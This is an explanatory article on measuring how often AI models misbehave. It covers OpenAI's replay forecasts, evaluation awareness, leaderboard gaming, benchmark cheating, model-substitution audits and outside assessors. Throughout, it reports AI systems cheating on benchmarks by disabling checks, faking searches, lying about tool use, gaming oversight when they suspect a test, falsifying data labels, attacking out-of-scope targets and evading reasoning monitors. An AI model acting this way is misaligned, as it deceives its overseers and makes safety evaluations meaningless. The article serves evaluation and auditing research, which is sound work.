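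$$\theta \ln\frac{\theta}{p} - \theta + p$$

These categories show how the average came out as it did. Rates and penalties are per 100,000 answers:

| | GPT-5.2 measured | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 measured | Penalty for forecast | Penalty for repeating old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 105 | 5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 73 | 17 |
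| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.2 | 97 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay's estimate for that failure was 21 times too low. Its estimate for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but this hurt its score more because fabricated facts are so common. Without that category, the replay would have had the better average. The result therefore depends heavily on one category and on a score that gives little weight to rare failures, including some of the most dangerous.

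The second hypothesis was that the replay would predict failure rates more accurately than estimates based on Challenging Prompts. It had more support than the first, but the result is hard to interpret. To turn benchmark scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. This method worked badly for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 failed none of the benchmark's prompts. The line therefore predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 answers, while the replay predicted 12.0 and the rate in actual use was 11.4.

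The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, and those didn't beat the benchmark convincingly (*p* = 0.13). After the release they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These beat the benchmark much more convincingly (*p* = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had made the benchmark's estimates look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the *p*-value to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they don't treat the hypothesis as confirmed.

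### Separating the two sources of error

A replay can give the wrong failure rate because the test setting differs from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If the replay reproduced the live product perfectly, the failure rate in this check would differ from the rate measured in the live product only by chance. The West Virginia team ran a similar check when it used its portable equipment alongside the laboratory's.

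Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) for when it continues its own, and *r*(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{mix of conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{test setting}}$$

The two errors can cancel out. For example, if using older conversations halves a failure's apparent rate and the test setting doubles it, the forecast is correct only by chance.

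For GPT-5.4, the mix of conversations never made an estimate wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the test setting must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers mainly blame software that generated the replayed answers differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the evidence comes from updates within one series of models, and a product that gave users new abilities could change their requests much more.

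The mix of conversations also shifts from week to week. In a typical category, failure rates varied more between weeks for a single model than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December and January, while the GPT-5.4 measurements dated from March. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

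Replays are harder when a model acts as an agent that edits files or sends requests to other systems, because an unreleased model with live access could do serious damage. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

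### Recognising a test

A benchmark can also mislead when the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. A second monitor looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise the model.

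| | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
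| AIME (school mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across these and two other groups of tests, the detector classified between 98.9% and 100% of runs as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved homework or people trying out the chatbot.

The AIME results show how recognising a test differs from thinking about being graded. Almost anyone could tell that the questions come from an exam, and the detector also identified them as exam questions when prompted. But the model rarely reasoned about grading while solving them, and it had no obvious reason to answer differently.

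Test recognition doesn't explain the weakness of Challenging Prompts particularly well, because those prompts come from real conversations and should contain few of these clues. They probably give misleading results mainly because OpenAI selected them for past failures. The comparison also doesn't show how often a model would recognise GAO's or CCDH's prompts, which looked more like chat than programming exercises.

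### Acting on it

When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if the model then behaves differently. The same study used monitors of GPT-5.2's reasoning to rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced its decisions. The average rating was 73 in the reward hacking tests, 51 in the scheming tests, 0.25 in AIME and 0.08 in real conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

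In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI uses the term *oversight gaming* for cases in which a model acts on its reasoning about a test in a way that undermines the result's meaning. A monitor identifies these cases from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI cautions that this can't establish cause. An experiment could establish cause by adding or removing clues that the model is being tested, keeping the task the same, and comparing the model's behavior.

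The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by contributing malicious code to a software project under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated.

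Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its targets were fake, the 12% figure would overstate the danger in real settings. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. But a model may wrongly conclude that its targets are fake. In real security incidents, models from other developers took out-of-scope actions after deciding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

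In a scenario run by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact confidence interval for Astra is narrow, from 0.10% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41% of runs at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It had drawn a similar conclusion about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes in a forum post.

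OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks gives some evidence that evaluation awareness doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement over Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 29% to 70%. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

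That check works only if a model writes down that it has noticed the test. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra and was better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

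The original coding traffic, which came from several models, had an awareness rate of 0.76%. Astra may generally be more suspicious than those models, or it may have detected flaws in the simulated tools. A judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but imperfect.

### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's production traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats without their names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast failure rates in ChatGPT. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When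 comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is surprisingly good for a two- to three-year-old sampling frame. Users knew that others might read their chats, so they may have left out sensitive questions. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that about two thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and that 3% contained only a greeting.

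WildChat is least accurate for failures that involve tools or longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the rest. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 for eight categories that include those six. These figures can't come from the same calculation, because a forecast can't miss by less than a factor of one. Both still suggest that outsiders should trust WildChat more for ordinary chat than for agents.

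Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misleading and similar conduct from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sample size is a bigger obstacle for rare failures. At GPT-5.4's measured rate of self-harm failures, 100,000 replays would be expected to produce about four, which would give an interval from 1 to 10 per 100,000.

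Anyone can use WildChat, a public set of conversations, to compare models from different developers, which private traffic doesn't allow. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked an OpenAI model to flag any misaligned answer. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may partly measure common faults, such as excessive compliance, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking from a second grader, but because it was also an OpenAI model, this doesn't rule out such a bias.

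### What the production rates leave out

The main study covers only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. People may well choose a temporary chat for a question they don't want on record. If the excluded conversations made up a third of all traffic and failed three times as often, the overall failure rate would be two thirds higher than the measured one.

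The grader's false alarms could have the opposite effect. The measured self-harm rate is 3.7 per 100,000, so if a grader wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 100,000, those errors would account for about a quarter of the rate. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but they don't report each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The same graders marked the forecasts and the real traffic, so a grader's mistakes could make both wrong by a similar amount and leave them in close agreement.

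OpenAI reports problems of this kind in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It says a low benchmark score on hate came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts, the category most responsible for the first hypothesis failing.

The rates are calculated per answer, so they don't measure how many users are affected or capture harm that builds up over a conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found that this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. But for agents that work for long periods, OpenAI says tests should match the length of real tasks, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a bad outcome.

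OpenAI estimates that the replay can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered a limit of about 3 in 100,000 answers, and their audit of real traffic found none. At the limit, they would have expected about 20 cases, and they assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. Their evidence for this assumption is thin, because the behaviour that the audit found in a retrospective check, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was fairly common.

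OpenAI also chose the categories, wrote the policies behind many of them, supplied the graders and holds the data. In its favour, the researchers filed their predictions publicly and reported that the main one had failed. They also corrected a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, even though the error had favoured their method. Anyone checking the rates would need access to the conversations, which outside staff placed inside the company might get.

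OpenAI now publishes some forecasts of how often a model will fail before releasing it. In April 2026 it estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 answers, not counting the effect of the product's other safeguards. It called the method experimental and expected the real rate to be lower. Outsiders can check that forecast only if OpenAI publishes the rate it measures after release, with and without those safeguards.

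## Whether testers reach the system the public uses

The largest error in OpenAI's replays came mainly from software that ran the model differently from the live product. OpenAI could trace the fault because it had access to both systems. Outside testers usually have access to only one, and people who read a benchmark score may have access to neither. Even a well-graded test with representative questions can therefore measure the failure rate of a system that differs from the one the public uses.

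### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score, which put Maverick in second place, belonged to an "experimental chat version", as the announcement mentioned. The version that people could download was different.

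LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena then added the released version, which came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, so some of its votes were due to style.

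heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had no explicit rule against customised versions and that the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental". But the leaderboard carried no notice that the freely available model might score differently. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

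The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires developers who list a model shortly before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Developers may still choose the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so a ranked model can behave differently from the same model in an app.

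### The best of many private versions

Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this kind of testing inflates scores even when the developer releases exactly the version that won. Every score includes some luck, and a developer that publishes only its best score is partly selecting for luck. If *N* equally good versions have true score *μ*, and chance scatters their measured scores with standard deviation *σ*, the best of them will score on average

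$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where *c* is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27. A typical score in the study had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, so *σ* was about 11. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 22 points too high. Legal vendors could get a similar benefit by withdrawing from a benchmark after a bad result.

To show the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that could hide the lower score would still benefit from the noise.

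The size of the benefit is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues give the gain in their simulation as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena says they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of its contests:

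$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. LMArena's figure is the more believable estimate of the effect of luck alone, which shrinks as new users vote on the published version, while real differences between versions remain. Two versions of a larger model, both of which Singh and colleagues considered good enough to release, scored 1097 and 1059. A developer that picks the first gets the version Arena's voters prefer, which may or may not make fewer mistakes.

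Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena still lets developers test several versions privately, but it now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

### Passing a benchmark by cheating

Even when testers reach the right model, it can pass a test in a way that wouldn't help a user. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman described such cases for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has set it up. They used an AI tool to search the records of CAISI's earlier tests, and people checked every case of successful cheating it found.

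| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

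These figures are lower limits, because the search could have missed cases. They are also averages across models, and all five cases CAISI found of code written to suit the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini. That is 1% of the 498 tasks it attempted, enough to change a close ranking but not to make a weak model look strong. The 4.8% comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them, so it depends heavily on a few badly protected servers.

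Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time. That figure may include failed attempts, which CAISI's percentages exclude.

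Cheating makes the benchmark's failure rate too low, because the model would fail if a user gave it a similar problem with no published answer. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the centre now runs its coding tests without internet access and has rewritten unclear rules. The old CVE-Bench rules left out the requirement to use the specified flaw, so some of the cheating may have been a reasonable reading of bad instructions. But programmers often use AI tools that can search the web, so an offline test measures a more restricted system than the one they have.

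### Checking which model a company serves

Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Other companies run these models and sell access through an API. A company can save money by *quantising* the model, or storing its weights less precisely, but this may change the answers. It could also retrain the model or substitute another one. Customers see only text, and models generate text partly at random, so getting two different answers to the same prompt doesn't prove that anything has changed.

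Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once. The tester sends a set of prompts to the original model and to the company's API, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester then measures *similarity*, the share of positions at which they have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set. The test statistic is

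$$D = \bar{s}_{\text{original}} + \bar{s}_{\text{API}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{between}}$$

Suppose two answers from the original model match at 20% of positions on average, two answers from the API match at 23%, and an answer from the model and one from the API match at 20%. Then *D* is 0.20 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.03. To find out whether chance could produce a value that large, the tester can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as high as 0.03, the tester concludes that the API serves something different from the original model.

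Gao and colleagues tried five methods in simulations, and comparing answers position by position needed the fewest samples, even though one extra word near the start of an answer shifts everything after it. With 25 prompts and about 250 answers from each of the two systems being compared, its median *power* (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It nearly always detected a switch to an unrelated model. It did much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though many people consider 16 bits precise enough.

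In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit original. They flagged 11: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. They flagged none from Microsoft's Azure, Together, Deepinfra or Anyscale. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. The researchers didn't show any of the companies the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a sceptic could easily have repeated it at the time.

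The test can flag an endpoint that is no worse than the original. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the main difference seemed to be that its answers were less varied. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The test can show that a published benchmark score may not apply to an endpoint, but the tester still has to measure the endpoint's own failure rate.

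### What a pass leaves open

A quantised endpoint would have passed the simulated test about a quarter of the time. The commercial audit used a stricter threshold, which made differences harder to detect, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may have been altered.

The result also applies only to the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses the method on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. On maths and science questions, one service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's own API. But according to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful. If a company added a filter only for medical questions, a test made up of exam questions would miss it.

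A larger obstacle for most of the tests in earlier sections is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models. Outsiders can compare a reseller with the developer's official API, as the shadow API study did, but they have no independent copy of the model to check the official API against. They also can't use this method to confirm that a chatbot app runs the model described in the developer's safety document, because the app adds instructions, search and filters that should change its answers even if the model is the same.

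### The model that Apple lets developers use

Sometimes a company openly benchmarks one version and supplies another. Apple puts a small, general language model on its devices and lets other companies' apps use it. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested this model on a laptop. Apple's technical report gives results for versions with extra training for particular tasks, and outside developers can't use those versions. The researchers don't dispute Apple's results, but people using other companies' apps can't expect the same performance.

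They asked 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and requested 310 harmless summaries. They gave the same tasks to three other small models:

| | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a false-premise question with confidence | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Refused a harmless summary | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary was faithful to its source | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

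The 95% interval for the 69.1% figure is 60% to 77%, so sampling error can't explain the gap between Apple's model and the others. The grading could explain a little of it. A program looked for set phrases showing that the model had declined or corrected the question, so it would have counted a correction in unusual words as a failure. The researchers ran the other models through an online service with different settings, which makes the ranking less certain than the rates for Apple's model.

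An app developer can change how often a system fails without changing the model. In one test, researchers used software that asked the model each question several times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed. Confident answers to false premises fell from 75% to 3%, but the system used more computing and gave fewer answers. Two apps built on the same model could therefore have very different failure rates, and neither rate would have to match the model's benchmark score.

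### Updates without notice

A developer can change a chatbot while keeping its name. If it does so halfway through a test, and the failure rate rises from 2% to 8%, the tester will report about 5%, which is wrong for both versions. If the update comes a week after the test, the report will accurately describe a system that nobody can use any more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

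Testers can at least find out whether something has changed. The method that Gao and colleagues developed also works without the original weights if the tester compares an API's answers today with its answers last month. In their experiments, it detected even brief extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. Training on computer code also changed how the model continued passages from Wikipedia, so a tester may detect an update with prompts on a quite different subject. As a precaution, a tester could send a small set of prompts before and after the main test, but to find out whether failures had become more or less common, the tester would have to repeat the main test, as Full Fact did every day.

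Some developers offer dated versions of a model through their APIs and promise not to change them. Testing a dated version makes a result easier to repeat, but people who use the developer's app may get a newer version with different instructions. Testing the app is closer to what the public gets, but the results are harder for others to check.

### If the provider recognises the tester

A model may recognise a test from the prompt, but the company that runs it might also recognise one from the name on the account, the payment card, the network address, or hundreds of similar requests in an hour. The company could then send those requests to a more careful model, much as Volkswagen's software turned on the full emissions controls during tests. Companies can also treat accounts differently without being dishonest. SpaceXAI, for example, says its moderation depends partly on the type of account.

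If the company recognises a share *d* of the test requests, the tester will measure

$$\text{observed rate} = d \times \text{rate of the careful version} + (1-d) \times \text{rate for the public}$$

If 90% of a tester's requests go to a careful version that fails 1% of the time, and the rest go to the public version, which fails 10% of the time, the test will show a failure rate of 1.9%. Sending more requests from the same accounts would make the tester more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to the public version's 10%.

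No test based on answers alone can rule out that a company serves testers a different model from the one the public uses. A company that recognises every test request can answer them all with the model it claims to serve, and the tester will get the same answers an honest company would give. Testers can only make their requests harder to recognise, by using many ordinary accounts and drawing prompts from real users' requests. If a company can't distinguish the test from ordinary use, it can improve the test result only by improving everyone's answers. A tester could also send the same prompts from an account in the tester's name and from volunteers' accounts, then use the test for served models to compare the two sets of answers.

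A company that substitutes a cheaper model at random is easier to detect, but the number of answers needed grows quickly. The statistic *D* estimates a squared distance. If the company uses the substitute for a share *ε* of requests, the expected value of *D* is

$$D_{\text{mixed}} = \varepsilon^2 \times D_{\text{full}}$$

so substitution on a tenth of requests gives a hundredth of the signal. Random variation in *D* shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, which means that the tester needs about 100 times as many answers, or 25,000 instead of 250 from each side. At less than a dollar for the original audit, that would still be affordable.

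A provider can offer a stronger guarantee by attaching a cryptographic proof to each answer, which lets anyone verify that a particular model produced it. But the provider has to cooperate, and the proofs take a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. The proof also would not cover any filters or instructions the app adds around the model.

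The Apple audit mostly avoided these problems, because the model ran on the researchers' own computer and Apple had little opportunity to give them a special version.

### Who may test without notice

Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, but the terms of service may forbid the test, as LexisNexis's terms did for automated queries. AI companies' terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safety measures, so a researcher who copied GAO's method to report a fault could violate those terms. The company could then close the account or, in principle, sue.

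A closed account can distort the result as well as end the test. GAO's investigators succeeded after many refusals, and a tester whose account is closed after the tenth refusal cannot find out whether the fiftieth request would have worked. But the ban may also be an effective safeguard, since it would stop a real attacker too, at least until they opened another account. Testers should therefore record the ban as an outcome and not discard the conversation.

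Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want people harmed by an auditor to still have a remedy. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't by itself stop a company from closing researchers' accounts. The company could exempt registered researchers from bans, but it would then know who they were, so their tests would no longer be covert. The tests would also leave out bans, which are one of the product's safeguards. The company could avoid most of this problem by promising to restore accounts once researchers have explained their tests.

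Governments can test without notice in the same way as anyone else, as GAO did with ordinary subscriptions. In the EU, a 2019 regulation on product checks explicitly lets national authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to use that power remotely for AI systems.

Newer rules for the most capable models rely more on tests that the company knows about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, and an Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues caution that when outsiders depend on a developer for non-public information, the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

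### Assessors inside the companies

Charnock and colleagues propose giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the company's own offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The assessment revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

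The chief executives of both companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators this kind of access, and Anthropic's promised an ongoing arrangement.

A covert tester sees only the public product's answers, but can publish without showing the company first. Assessors inside a company can see far more, but what they may publish depends on their agreement with it. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting the company redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They also want evaluators to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

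An assessor who works in the company's building can't make a surprise visit, but can still choose which records to examine without telling the company in advance. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option but prefer continuous assessment because companies change their systems often.

Access doesn't guarantee that assessors will measure what happens to the public. The minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend covers monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended, but not the failure rate in ordinary use. To measure that rate, assessors would need permission to draw their own random sample of production traffic, grade it, and check the company's records of which model and safeguards handled each conversation.
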